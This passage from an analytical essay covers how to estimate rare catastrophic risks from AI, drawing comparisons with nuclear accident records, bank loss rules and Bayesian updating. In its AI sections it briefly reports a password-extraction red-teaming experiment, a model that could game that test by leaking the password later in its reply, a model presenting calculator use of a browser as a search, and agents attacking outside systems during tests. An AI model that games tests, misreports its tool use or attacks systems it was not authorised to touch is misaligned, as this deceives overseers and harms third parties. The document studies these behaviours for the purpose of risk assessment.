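They attribute such errors partly to tails that curve away from the straight line and partly to test sets that lack the most dangerous kinds of prompt. In one experiment, they told a model never to reveal a password and then tried to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing no such attacks, while a set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. Extrapolating from ordinary attacks could not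 predict the effect of the optimised ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model itself so that its worst failures would lie closer to the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. They trained only small models (up to 8 billion parameters). They also warn that a model could learn to score well without becoming safer, such as by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked for this in 8,064 longer replies and found no leaks from the trained model and 388 from the original.

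Measuring rare failures better would reduce the need to extrapolate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. To avoid sampling so many answers, the researchers altered each model to make harmful answers more common and then corrected for the change. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely as it would be from the original. The original model's rate is then 50 ÷ 500 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly. But harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so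 the rate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate for another.

Another approach is to estimate the probability of an extreme outcome in stages. If 10% of prompts make a model's answer unusually long, and 10% of prompts similar to those make it much longer still, the combined probability is 1%. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this principle to estimate the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. A search can also miss the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that one common method often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest outputs, and so estimates their probability as zero.

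OpenAI has checked forecasts of model misbehaviour against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an existing model and had its successor write the next reply. For GPT-5.4, they predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate in real use was 35.2. Overall, the simulation failed its preregistered test of predicting better than an assumption that the previous model's rates would continue, though it beat that assumption for most behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

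OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour that rare would still occur 5,000 times a day. Assessing rarer behaviours requires extrapolation or a deliberate search for failures.

### When the model itself is wrong

A risk analysis gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

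P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and in that case the probability of disaster is one in 1,000. The total is

(0.999 × 0.000000001) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the report's own estimate even smaller would hardly change the total.

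A one in 1,000 chance that a risk analysis is seriously flawed may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives may depend on them. A risk analysis can go wrong in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the arithmetic. If each had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the whole analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

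The correction matters most for very small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below one in 10⁴⁰. Even a one in a trillion chance of an error in the underlying physics would be far larger than that.

One objection is that a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be far higher. Another objection is that no argument is certain, so the problem never goes away. They reply that a second, independent argument can reduce it. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both will be flawed only one time in a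 million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. For AI, independent arguments may be hard to find, since two analyses that rely on the same tests of the same model could fail for the same reason.

A harder problem is that P(X | not A) is usually a guess. If it were one in 10 rather than one in 1,000, the total would be one in 10,000. The formula therefore works better as a check on overconfidence than as a way to calculate risk. If a developer's argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a 10% yearly risk of disaster, the total yearly risk is at least one in 1,000. The developer then cannot claim to meet a limit of one in 10,000, however small the modelled estimate is.

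### Records kept by survivors

A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. If 1,000 planets each had a 50% chance of a giant asteroid impact, on average 500 would escape. If intelligent life evolved on all of those and on one in ten of the planets that were hit, 550 planets would have observers. Only 50 of those 550, or 9%, would have an impact in their history, although the true chance was 50%. If intelligent life could never evolve after an impact, observers would never find one in their past, however common impacts were.

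In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the claim of bias. One argument against the claim is that survival is evidence about the risk. John Leslie, another philosopher, gave the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but would still have good reason to suspect that the shooters missed on purpose.

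The disagreement affects how much we can infer from humanity's own history. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years. If that survival counts as evidence, the rule of three implies that our yearly risk of extinction from natural causes was probably below one in 100,000. The bound fails if observers have to take their survival for granted, because they would have found the same unbroken history at any level of risk.

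Some evidence avoids the problem, such as craters on the Moon, which can help show how often asteroids arrive whether or not anyone on Earth survived them. AI has no such record. But the effect is negligible for the thresholds that developers have published, since an incident that kills 50 people or does $1 billion of damage leaves billions of people alive to record it. It matters only for disasters that could kill most of humanity, and AI's short history would provide little evidence about those in any case.

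### Risks that nobody has listed

Extreme value theory extends known kinds of failure to greater extremes, but it doesn't cover kinds that nobody has thought of. Some critics say that AI developers don't cover them either. Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The three write for themselves, not for the whole institute. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where people need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detection, and avoid the mines they cannot yet detect. They found that the five frameworks they reviewed largely neglected dangers that cannot yet be detected.

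Anthropic, for instance, promised in its policy to make a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. The same policy left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that not understanding a risk is no evidence that it is low. They want developers to publish numerical estimates for all sources of risk, including unknown ones, and to stop when the total is too high.

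The reviewed frameworks date from December 2023 to March 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced theirs. The European Commission's code now requires a safety margin for uncertainty, which partly addresses the criticism, but a margin on each listed risk does not cover risks missing from the list.

Records can show how often surprises occur, even though nobody can estimate an unknown risk directly. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a simple method. If 10 of 200 recorded incidents are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. OpenAI's simulations provide similar evidence, as Williams and colleagues found one new kind of misalignment across four releases. These figures don't measure how harmful the next surprise will be, and they apply to new systems only if those systems produce surprises at the same rate as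 old ones. Still, a developer that regularly discovers new kinds of failure should not assign zero risk to the ones it has yet to find.

### Setting limits with the tail in mind

The simplest response is to add a safety margin, but an analyst could not tell from the record how large it should be. In the Pareto example, tripling the average from a record without large incidents would raise it from 3.8 to about 11, the true average. If the exponent were 1.05 instead of 1.1, a similar record would average about 4.2 but the true average would be 21, so the analyst would have to multiply by five.

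Limits on exceedance probability are less sensitive to the tail. The table shows how the average and the chance of a very large incident change over the range of exponents that 100 incidents would leave open:

| Exponent | Average damage (multiple of minimum) | Chance that an incident exceeds 1,000 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Infinite | 1 in 500 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1.3 | 4.3 | 1 in 7,900 |

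A sixteenfold range is wide, but a regulator can apply a limit to its upper end, which is impossible with an infinite average. A single limit treats an incident just over the chosen amount the same as one a million times larger. A regulator can reduce this problem by setting several limits, allowing lower probabilities for greater harms.

Worst-case limits cap the amount of harm that can occur. A factory that stores ten tonnes of a toxic gas cannot release more than ten. For AI, a developer could restrict how much money an agent can spend, how many copies run at once or which networks they can reach. Such limits need no estimate of probability, but they work only as long as the restrictions hold. Collman and colleagues doubt that frontier developers know the bounds of what they are building. A spending cap also does not stop a model from giving a user dangerous information.

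A precautionary rule forbids an activity until its developer shows that it is safe enough. This suits irreversible harms, where it would be too late to learn from the first disaster. It also makes the developer bear the consequences of not knowing the risk, and the developer is usually best placed to find out. However, the rule would forbid almost every activity if it were applied literally.

Any policy that gives great weight to unlikely disasters faces the same objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Suppose someone claims that a new chatbot has a one in a trillion chance of ending humanity and preventing 10¹⁶ future lives. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of 10,000 lives, enough to breach any plausible cap on expected harm, and the claimant can always name a larger number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends taking improbable disasters seriously, replies that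 the objection has little relevance to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

That reply is only as reliable as the claimed probabilities, which vary enormously between experts. But regulators can guard against the objection without ignoring rare disasters. They can limit the exceedance probability, since such a limit does not become stricter when someone imagines a bigger disaster. They can also require a plausible mechanism before they act, and count the risks of restriction, such as delaying a model that would help to stop a pandemic. Pascal's mugging is a good reason to distrust arguments that depend on a probability of one in a trillion, but not to dismiss a risk of one in 10,000 a year, the level at which nuclear regulators already set limits.

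## Deciding which past cases count, and why the worst are left out

Nuclear power has a long enough record to check a limit of one in 10,000 a year against experience. But the result depends on which accidents people count, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Counting core melts

The world's power reactors had run for 20,551 reactor-years by 17 January 2026, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Three accidents in that time melted or destroyed much of a reactor core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. At Fukushima, an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the cooling systems and three reactors melted, so the total is five if reactors are counted instead of accidents. Some analysts leave out Chernobyl because its reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that Western countries never built.

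The table compares the four possible rates these choices give with three other figures. The US regulator's benchmark for modelled estimates of core damage is one in 10,000. Before 2011, people often cited one in 100,000 for severe accidents (Downer, 2013, *Disowning Fukushima*). The French manufacturer Areva estimated one in 1.4 million for its newer EPR reactor (Raju, 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*).

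| Cases counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Multiple of 1 in 10,000 | Multiple of 1 in 100,000 | Multiple of 1 in 1.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All melted reactors | 5 | 1 in 4,110 | 2.4 | 24 | 340 |
| Melted reactors except Chernobyl | 4 | 1 in 5,138 | 1.9 | 19 | 270 |
| All accidents | 3 | 1 in 6,850 | 1.5 | 15 | 210 |
| Accidents except Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 10,276 | 0.97 | 10 | 140 |

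An official could use the last row to report that the industry meets the US benchmark, or the first row to report that it misses by a factor of 2.4. With the 415 reactors now operating, the first row implies a melted reactor about every 10 years, and the last implies an accident about every 25 years. At a rate of one in 100,000 reactor-years, the interval would be about 240 years.

Chance matters too, because there have been so few accidents. If the true rate were one in 10,000 and accidents were independent, there would still be a 34% chance of three or more by now. At one in 100,000, the chance of two or more would be 2%. So the record does not rule out the US benchmark, but it casts serious doubt on one in 100,000 as an average for the reactors that have operated, whether or not Chernobyl is counted.

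Raju counts the three Fukushima reactors separately because each contributes its own operating years to the total. That is correct for the average rate at which reactors melt down. But a single tsunami disabled all three, so their meltdowns are not independent evidence of how often accidents start. Someone estimating that rate should count Fukushima once and, strictly, divide by the operating years of sites rather than reactors.

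An analyst who excludes Chernobyl because RBMKs are different should also exclude the years that RBMKs ran safely. Those total roughly 600 reactor-years, about 3% of all reactor-years, so removing them only changes the rate for the other four melted reactors from one in 5,138 reactor-years to about one in 5,000. But the RBMKs then have their own rate of about one in 600, and Russia still operates several of them.

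### Why published counts differ

Raju lists eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years to the end of 2012, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima as a single accident lowers the rate to one in 2,541. His list includes partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, and at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives almost the same rate, one in 1,900, from a list of ten core melts that includes experimental reactors. The Ecologist's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014) cites the physicist M. V. Ramana, who estimates one in 3,000, and Taebi and colleagues, who estimate between one in 1,300 and one in 3,600.

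In *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, counts only three significant accidents. It mentions Greifswald and about ten other core melts, but most of those ten happened in military or experimental reactors, and it says the melting cores caused no hazard outside the plants. Its count differs from Raju's partly because he wants to test predictions of how often cores melt, so he includes small melts, while the association is describing the danger to the public. They also disagree about Three Mile Island, which Raju classes as a large release of radioactivity and the association describes as contained.

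Analysts can also select accidents by cost. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* uses each accident's cost in dollars instead of relying on the official international scale of nuclear events, and so includes more than three times as many accidents as studies that use the scale alone.

Raju then tests the manufacturers' figures, including an estimated core-damage rate of one in 10 million for a Russian design in India. He calculates that the chance of the true rate being that low is less than one in 10²³. He assumes that all reactors have the same constant rate, but reports that the conclusion holds even if safety improved exponentially or varied widely between regions. His result is strong evidence that such a figure could not describe past reactors, but weaker evidence about new designs, which might improve on the old ones in a single large step.

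The main argument for discounting old accidents is that reactors may have become safer since. Visualizing Energy points out that most core melts happened in the industry's early years and that technology and regulation have changed greatly since then. The World Nuclear Association cites an OECD report in which the calculated frequency of a large radioactive release is 1,600 times lower for reactors under construction than for the first generation. But that figure comes from modelling, so it can't be used to check whether the models are right.

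Near misses provide better evidence of improvement. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used them to estimate the core-damage rate, mainly for second-generation Western reactors. They found major improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent rate close to current modelled values. Their method relies partly on the models, so it is not a fully independent check, but it supports giving recent years more weight. They still think models are weakest at estimating the overall level of risk, and that analysts should combine them with the statistical record. A 2003 MIT study gave similar advice, which the campaign group WISE International quotes in *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*.

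### Four ways to set an accident aside

In *Disowning Fukushima*, the sociologist John Downer asks why people continued to trust nuclear risk calculations after the Fukushima accident. He identifies four arguments people use to claim that an accident does not discredit the calculations that had made its risk seem negligible.

According to what Downer calls the interpretive defence, Fukushima's risk assessment did not fail. Engineers design a plant to withstand a stated set of conditions, its "design basis", and the tsunami was larger than the one Fukushima was designed to withstand. The American Nuclear Society even suggested that Fukushima could count as a "success", given the scale of the natural disaster. Downer replies that choosing realistic conditions is part of assessing the risk, so a design basis that leaves out a possible tsunami is a mistake in the assessment.

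Another argument, the relevance defence, is that the failed plant was unlike others. Commentators described Fukushima as old or blamed Japanese regulation, although an American company had designed the reactors, 23 plants in the United States still used the same type, and regulators had repeatedly reviewed it and declared it safe. Western officials had earlier called Chernobyl "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident". Three years before that accident, the IAEA's head of safety had written that the design of the RBMK, Chernobyl's reactor type, made a meltdown like Three Mile Island's "practically impossible".

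The compliance defence is that the people who broke the rules were to blame. Investigators found serious failings by Fukushima's operator and regulator. Downer answers that people in every large organisation sometimes break rules, and that no set of rules covers every situation. So an estimate that assumes people always follow the rules is wrong in the same way as one that assumes too few earthquakes.

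Finally, the redemption defence accepts that the assessment was wrong but claims that experts have corrected it. Downer agrees that experts learn from accidents, but objects that correcting the errors they found does not show how many others remain. He also doubts that all the promised corrections happened. In 2012 the US regulator licensed two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to adopt its post-Fukushima changes, and its chairman voted against the decision for that reason.

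Downer accepts that each defence contains some truth. But together they can excuse almost any accident, because investigators will nearly always find an unusual design, a broken rule or a fault that someone has since repaired. If all accidents are treated as exceptions, none of them can count as evidence against the estimate.

His broader claim that experts cannot calculate such probabilities at all is less convincing, because even the crude counts above are accurate enough to rule out a probability of one in 100,000 for past reactors.

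### The tsunami of 869

The design basis for the Fukushima nuclear plant left out a tsunami that had already happened. In the year 869, an earthquake sent a tsunami across the plain around Sendai, north of where the plant now stands, and a court chronicle recorded about 1,000 deaths. The plant's designers in the 1960s allowed for a tsunami of only 3.1 metres, the height that waves from an earthquake in Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised the figure to about 6 metres.

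By then, geologists had found sand from the 869 tsunami several kilometres inland, along with signs that similar tsunamis had struck roughly every 1,000 years. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a repeat would reach about 9 metres at the plant. A separate calculation, which assumed a great earthquake directly off Fukushima, gave up to 15.7 metres. TEPCO said it did not act because researchers had not settled where such earthquakes could occur, and it asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question. A geologist raised the 869 tsunami at a regulatory review in 2009, but the regulator left it for later. The tsunami of March 2011 flooded the plant to a height of about 15 metres.

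The real scientific uncertainty was a reason to consider a wider range of possible tsunamis, not to leave out the largest. An event that happens about once in 1,000 years is ten times more frequent than a limit of once in 10,000 years allows, so a plant has to survive it to meet the limit.

Including the 869 tsunami might not have been enough to save Fukushima, because the ground around the melted reactors was 10 metres above the sea, but it would at least have shown that the 6-metre figure was too low. Another company, Tohoku Electric, considered the 869 tsunami when planning its Onagawa plant, further north, and built it 14.8 metres above the sea. The 2011 tsunami reached about 13 metres there, and all three reactors shut down safely.

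### Rules that permit exclusion

Banks have a formal procedure for dropping past cases. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, requires banks to hold capital against operational losses such as fraud, computer failures and fines. Under its 2017 standard, a large bank's own losses over the past ten years affect the amount:

capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (L ÷ B)^0.8)

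B depends on the size of the bank's business, and L is 15 times its average yearly loss. Suppose B is €1 billion, and the bank lost €50 million in each of the ten years and also paid a single fine of €1 billion. Its average loss is €150 million a year, and it needs €1.29 billion of capital. Without the fine, the average is €50 million and the bank needs €0.92 billion, 29% less.

The committee allows a bank to exclude a loss that is no longer relevant to its risks, for example because it has sold the business responsible. The bank's supervisor must approve, and has to consider whether the same cause could produce losses elsewhere in the bank. Unless the bank has sold or closed the business, the loss must first stay in the record for a minimum period, such as three years. The bank must also publish the number and total value of its exclusions, which the committee says should be rare. (The standard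 also lets countries leave past losses out of the formula altogether, as the EU and Britain have done.)

For each danger in its National Risk Register, the British government describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after discounting highly unlikely variations. The government says this allows proportionate emergency planning. Hospitals and councils cannot prepare for everything, and a scenario too extreme to plan for would not help them.

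The results depend on what officials consider plausible. In the 2017 register, they estimated that a flu pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people in Britain, but that a new infectious disease other than flu might kill up to 100. Covid-19, which fell in the second category, killed more than 200,000. In 2024, the public inquiry into the pandemic criticised the government for relying on a single scenario, a flu pandemic.

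A 1978 rule required American federal agencies to analyse the worst case in an environmental impact statement when they lacked important information about a project's effects and could not reasonably get it. In 1983, for example, a court required officials to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo of oil in a Texas bay. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the requirement in 1986, arguing that it had led to endless speculation because anyone could make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune.

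On 25 April 1986, the day before the explosion at Chernobyl, the US Council on Environmental Quality published a rule withdrawing its requirement for worst-case analysis in environmental impact statements. Agencies still had to consider catastrophes of low probability if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. The new wording was a sensible response to invented disasters, but it gave agencies less reason to investigate dangers that nobody had studied. The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989, and the council rescinded all its regulations on impact statements in 2025.

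### What AI frameworks leave out

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework filters out some risks before anyone estimates them, because OpenAI closely tracks only capabilities that meet five criteria. A capability that fails any of them can become a research category, which OpenAI studies without applying the same thresholds and safeguards.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked group. It said that the risks did not fit its criteria, that the framework was for harms meeting its definition of severe, and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would handle persuasion through its other policies, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and would continue to investigate influence operations. These reasons could justify a different kind of safeguard, but they do not show that the total harm is small, because slightly misleading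 a million voters could matter even if no individual case did.

Limits on the severity of a single incident miss accumulated harm in the same way. Suppose bad medical advice from a chatbot contributes to 20 deaths a week, in unconnected cases around the world. More than 1,000 people would die in a year, but no single incident would reach the 50-death threshold in OpenAI's legal framework. The Preparedness Framework does not refer to single incidents, but its requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy also tends to exclude damage that builds up slowly. A developer could capture this kind of harm by adding up all the harm from one cause over a year.

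Coverage of internal use is also limited. The 2025 text covers internal-only agents if they represent a substantial increase in capability. OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capabilities, and safeguards during development for any Critical model. In general, it assesses a deployment if the deployment might reach a threshold and no existing safeguards report addresses the risks. This saves repeated work on familiar systems. But if staff gradually gave a familiar agent wider access, each step might be too small to require a new assessment.

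OpenAI classes nuclear and radiological threats as a research category for different reasons. It says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that the materials and equipment are hard to obtain. The difficulty of obtaining them is evidence that the risk is lower, but the need for a classified setting only shows that OpenAI cannot measure the risk. Governments can do some of this work, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting. A developer could publish the overall result of such a test without revealing anything secret.

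Developers may also want to discount incidents that happened during tests, especially when they can blame a misconfigured test. In the British hacking challenge, misbehaviour also occurred in runs without the faulty prompts, so the prompts cannot explain all of it.

An incident caused by a misconfiguration still helps analysts estimate what happens after such mistakes, which operators can also make in ordinary use. If one run in 50 is misconfigured, and agents attack an outside system in 20% of those runs, misconfiguration leads to an attack in one run in 250 overall. An analyst who dropped every misconfigured run would put that risk at zero.

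### Reasons and motives

Critics often suspect that an organisation excluded a case to protect itself, but the evidence is usually indirect. Downer quotes a British civil servant who, in an email written soon after the Fukushima accident, wanted to show that the events were "all part of the safety processes of this 1960's reactor". The Ferret, a Scottish news site, reports that Britain's business department emailed nuclear companies and their trade body two days after the tsunami. The civil servant's email shows concern about the industry's reputation, but not why any engineer left Fukushima out of a calculation.

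In another paper, Downer recommends tempering accusations of deception, because the technical evidence is often ambiguous. The same caution applies to OpenAI, whose framework gives no evidence that the company stopped tracking persuasion for commercial reasons. A stated reason can be good or bad whatever the motive behind it, so it makes sense to judge the reason first.

Fixing the cause of an accident is a good reason to give the accident less weight, but rarely a reason to ignore it. NASA redesigned the booster seals after Challenger and changed the foam after Columbia. An analyst who dropped both losses because of these repairs would count none in 135 shuttle flights, although two crews died. An analyst who thinks a repair prevents 90% of similar accidents could count the original as a tenth of an accident.

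There is a stronger case for leaving out an accident as not comparable if the difference affects its cause. Chernobyl's RBMK reactor became more reactive as its cooling water boiled away, whereas most Western designs become less reactive. Chernobyl is therefore a poor guide to how a Western reactor would behave. It is still relevant to how often operators switch off safety systems, as they did there during a test.

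Analysts sometimes remove an outlier because it dominates the average. This is reasonable if the number is an error, such as a misplaced decimal point. If the event was real, it dominates the average because it caused much of the total harm. In the banking example, the single fine accounts for two-thirds of the decade's losses. An analyst who wants a steadier figure can report the typical loss separately, without calling it the average.

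Leaving out the worst cases because no action would follow from including them makes sense for emergency planning but not for risk thresholds. A council may have no useful way to prepare for an extreme disaster, but a regulator deciding whether to license a reactor or an AI model can always refuse.

Cost can justify spending less on analysing a remote possibility or rejecting a safeguard, but it is not evidence of how probable the harm is. A developer that cannot afford to study a risk should report it as unknown, because leaving it out has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero.

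Companies may also worry that an estimate will make them liable. Raju uses the debate over liability for nuclear accidents to argue that the nuclear industry does not trust its own risk estimates when money is at stake. If a reactor had a one in 1.4 million chance each year of an accident costing $200 billion, the expected cost would be only about $140,000 a year, which a power company could easily pay. But a company might believe the estimate and still refuse to accept liability, because one accident would bankrupt it. Companies' fear of liability gives regulators a reason to protect those that report near misses honestly, as aviation does.

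Reputation is the weakest reason for leaving out the worst cases, because it concerns what the public will think of the evidence. Downer cites 2004 US nuclear guidance advising officials against statements such as "I cannot guarantee", on the grounds that they could add to public outrage. That is a bad rule for deciding what to include in an estimate, though it may be sound advice for a press conference.

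### Tests for a justified exclusion

Analysts should set the rule for excluding cases before they know its effect. A count of nuclear accidents that starts in 2013 contains no core melts in about 5,300 reactor-years, while one that starts in 2011 contains three. Either date might be defensible, but an analyst who has already seen the totals can pick the date that gives the preferred result. Basel's requirements for exclusion existed before any particular bank asked to exclude a fine, so they are harder to adjust to suit that bank.

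If a past case is left out because its cause has been fixed, there should be evidence that the fix works. The absence of reactor meltdowns since 2012 is weak evidence of improvement. Before then, five reactors had melted down in 15,247 reactor-years, and at that rate there would be an 18% chance of no meltdowns in the next 5,300 even if nothing had improved. AI developers can gather evidence much faster by repeating the test. If an agent misbehaved in 8% of independent runs, there would be a 19% chance of seeing 20 clean runs after a fix that did nothing. It would take 36 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

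The same standard has to apply to reassuring cases. Suppose a developer runs an agent 100 times and later finds that 60 of the runs were misconfigured. The agent misbehaved in nine of those 60 and in one of the other 40.

| What the developer removes | Calculation | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |
| All misconfigured runs | 1 ÷ 40 | 2.5% |
| Only the nine misconfigured runs with misbehaviour | 1 ÷ 91 | 1.1% |

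The developer kept 51 runs with the same fault only because they ended well, which makes the last figure misleading. Similarly, anyone who drops early reactor accidents because the technology has changed must also drop the accident-free years from that period.

Finally, the developer should publish the result with and without the excluded cases. If both results are on the same side of the threshold, the exclusion does not affect the decision. If they are on opposite sides, someone independent of the developer should approve the exclusion, as a supervisor does for a bank. For example, the recorded rate of nuclear accidents is one per 6,850 reactor-years with Chernobyl and one per 10,276 without it. Both rates exceed a limit of one per 100,000, so excluding Chernobyl would not change the decision. Under a limit of one per 10,000, the industry would pass only if Chernobyl were excluded.

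## Combining both estimates and turning them into a capability threshold

An analyst who has decided which past cases count may still have two very different estimates of the same risk. For nuclear reactors, the recorded rate of one accident per 6,850 reactor-years is about 200 times the rate that Areva modelled for its newer design. Bayesian updating combines the two estimates according to how much evidence supports each. The analyst starts with the modelled estimate, decides how many years of data it is worth, and then adjusts it using the record. A regulator could instead use the higher figure to be cautious, or average the two, but neither choice accounts for the strength of the evidence.

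The European Commission's code accepts both kinds of evidence but does not specify how to combine them. Researchers have begun to propose Bayesian methods for AI. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests starting from the usual rate of harm in a field, such as medical imaging or algorithmic trading, and refining it as an organisation collects incident data. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes separate starting estimates for a system's data, hardware and model, which operators would keep revising while the system runs.

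### Updating an event rate

The standard method for event rates is the gamma-Poisson model. It assumes that events happen independently at a constant average rate. The analyst doesn't know that rate, so describes the possible values with a gamma distribution, a curve with two settings called the shape (α) and the rate (β). The second name is confusing, because β is measured in years here. This starting distribution is the prior, and its average is α ÷ β. After n events in T years,

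updated events per year = (α + n) ÷ (β + T)

The analyst adds the recorded events to α and the recorded years, T, to β, then divides the first total by the second. The prior therefore acts like an earlier record of α events in β years. The result is also a weighted average of the modelled and recorded rates, in which the modelled rate has weight β ÷ (β + T).

*Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how often power sources suddenly disconnect from the grid. Some wind farms had not disconnected in four years of data. Dividing events by time would have given them a rate of zero, which makes no physical sense for a working wind farm. The formula gave them a small positive rate, based mostly on the prior. One undersea cable had disconnected 53 times, so its own record almost entirely determined its estimate.

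### One attack in two years

The cyberattack model described earlier predicts 0.1 successful attacks a year, each with a 6.7% chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage, which gives a yearly risk of 0.67%. Suppose the risk threshold is 1% a year, and two analysts accept the modelled rate but disagree about how much to trust it.

One analyst chooses a weak prior, with a shape of 0.5 and a rate of 5, which gives the model the same weight as five years of records. Under this prior, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between one attack every 2,500 years or so and one every 2.6 years. The other analyst chooses a strong prior, with a shape of 5 and a rate of 50. It has the same average, but its 90% range is narrower, from one attack every 25 years to one every 5.5 years. The table shows what each analyst would conclude after two years.

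| Prior | Attacks in two years | Updated attacks per year | Yearly chance of an attack above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 0.5 ÷ 7 = 0.071 | 0.5% |
| Weak | 1 | 1.5 ÷ 7 = 0.214 | 1.4% |
| Strong | 0 | 5 ÷ 52 = 0.096 | 0.6% |
| Strong | 1 | 6 ÷ 52 = 0.115 | 0.8% |

A single attack raises the estimated risk above the threshold with the weak prior but not with the strong one. The analysts used the same model, record and threshold, so their results differ only because they gave the model different weights. The estimate stays below the threshold if the prior counts for more than about 14 years of records.

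Either prior can lead to a bad decision. With the strong prior, the estimated risk would rise above 1% only after three attacks in two years. If the modelled rate were correct, that would happen in only about one in 870 two-year periods, so the analyst would keep trusting the model long after most people had stopped. With the weak prior, chance affects the estimate too much. If the true rate is 0.1 a year, there is an 18% chance of at least one attack in two years, and one attack would be enough to stop an activity whose risk is acceptable. If the true rate is 0.3 a year, the risk is twice the threshold, but there is a 55% chance of no attack in two years, and the estimate would then fall to 0.5%.

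A developer should therefore fix and publish the prior's weight before seeing the record. After an attack, a company that wanted to continue could argue for a prior worth 20 years about as easily as one worth 10. A regulator could also require results for both a weak and a strong prior, and investigate further if the two results fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

The weight should reflect how uncertain the model's estimate is. If experts' plausible range for the attack rate spans a factor of about ten, a prior with a shape of 2.5 and a rate of 25 roughly matches it. One attack in two years then gives a risk of about 0.9%. But experts are often too confident. Most forecasters, for example, greatly overestimated how well novices with LLMs would do in the laboratory trial. Such errors are a reason to use a weaker prior than the experts' ranges imply.

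More data eventually makes the choice of prior unimportant, but this can take a long time, and few AI models stay in use for even two years. After four attacks in 20 years, the weak prior would still give a risk of 1.2% and the strong one 0.9%.

### Near misses and missing reports

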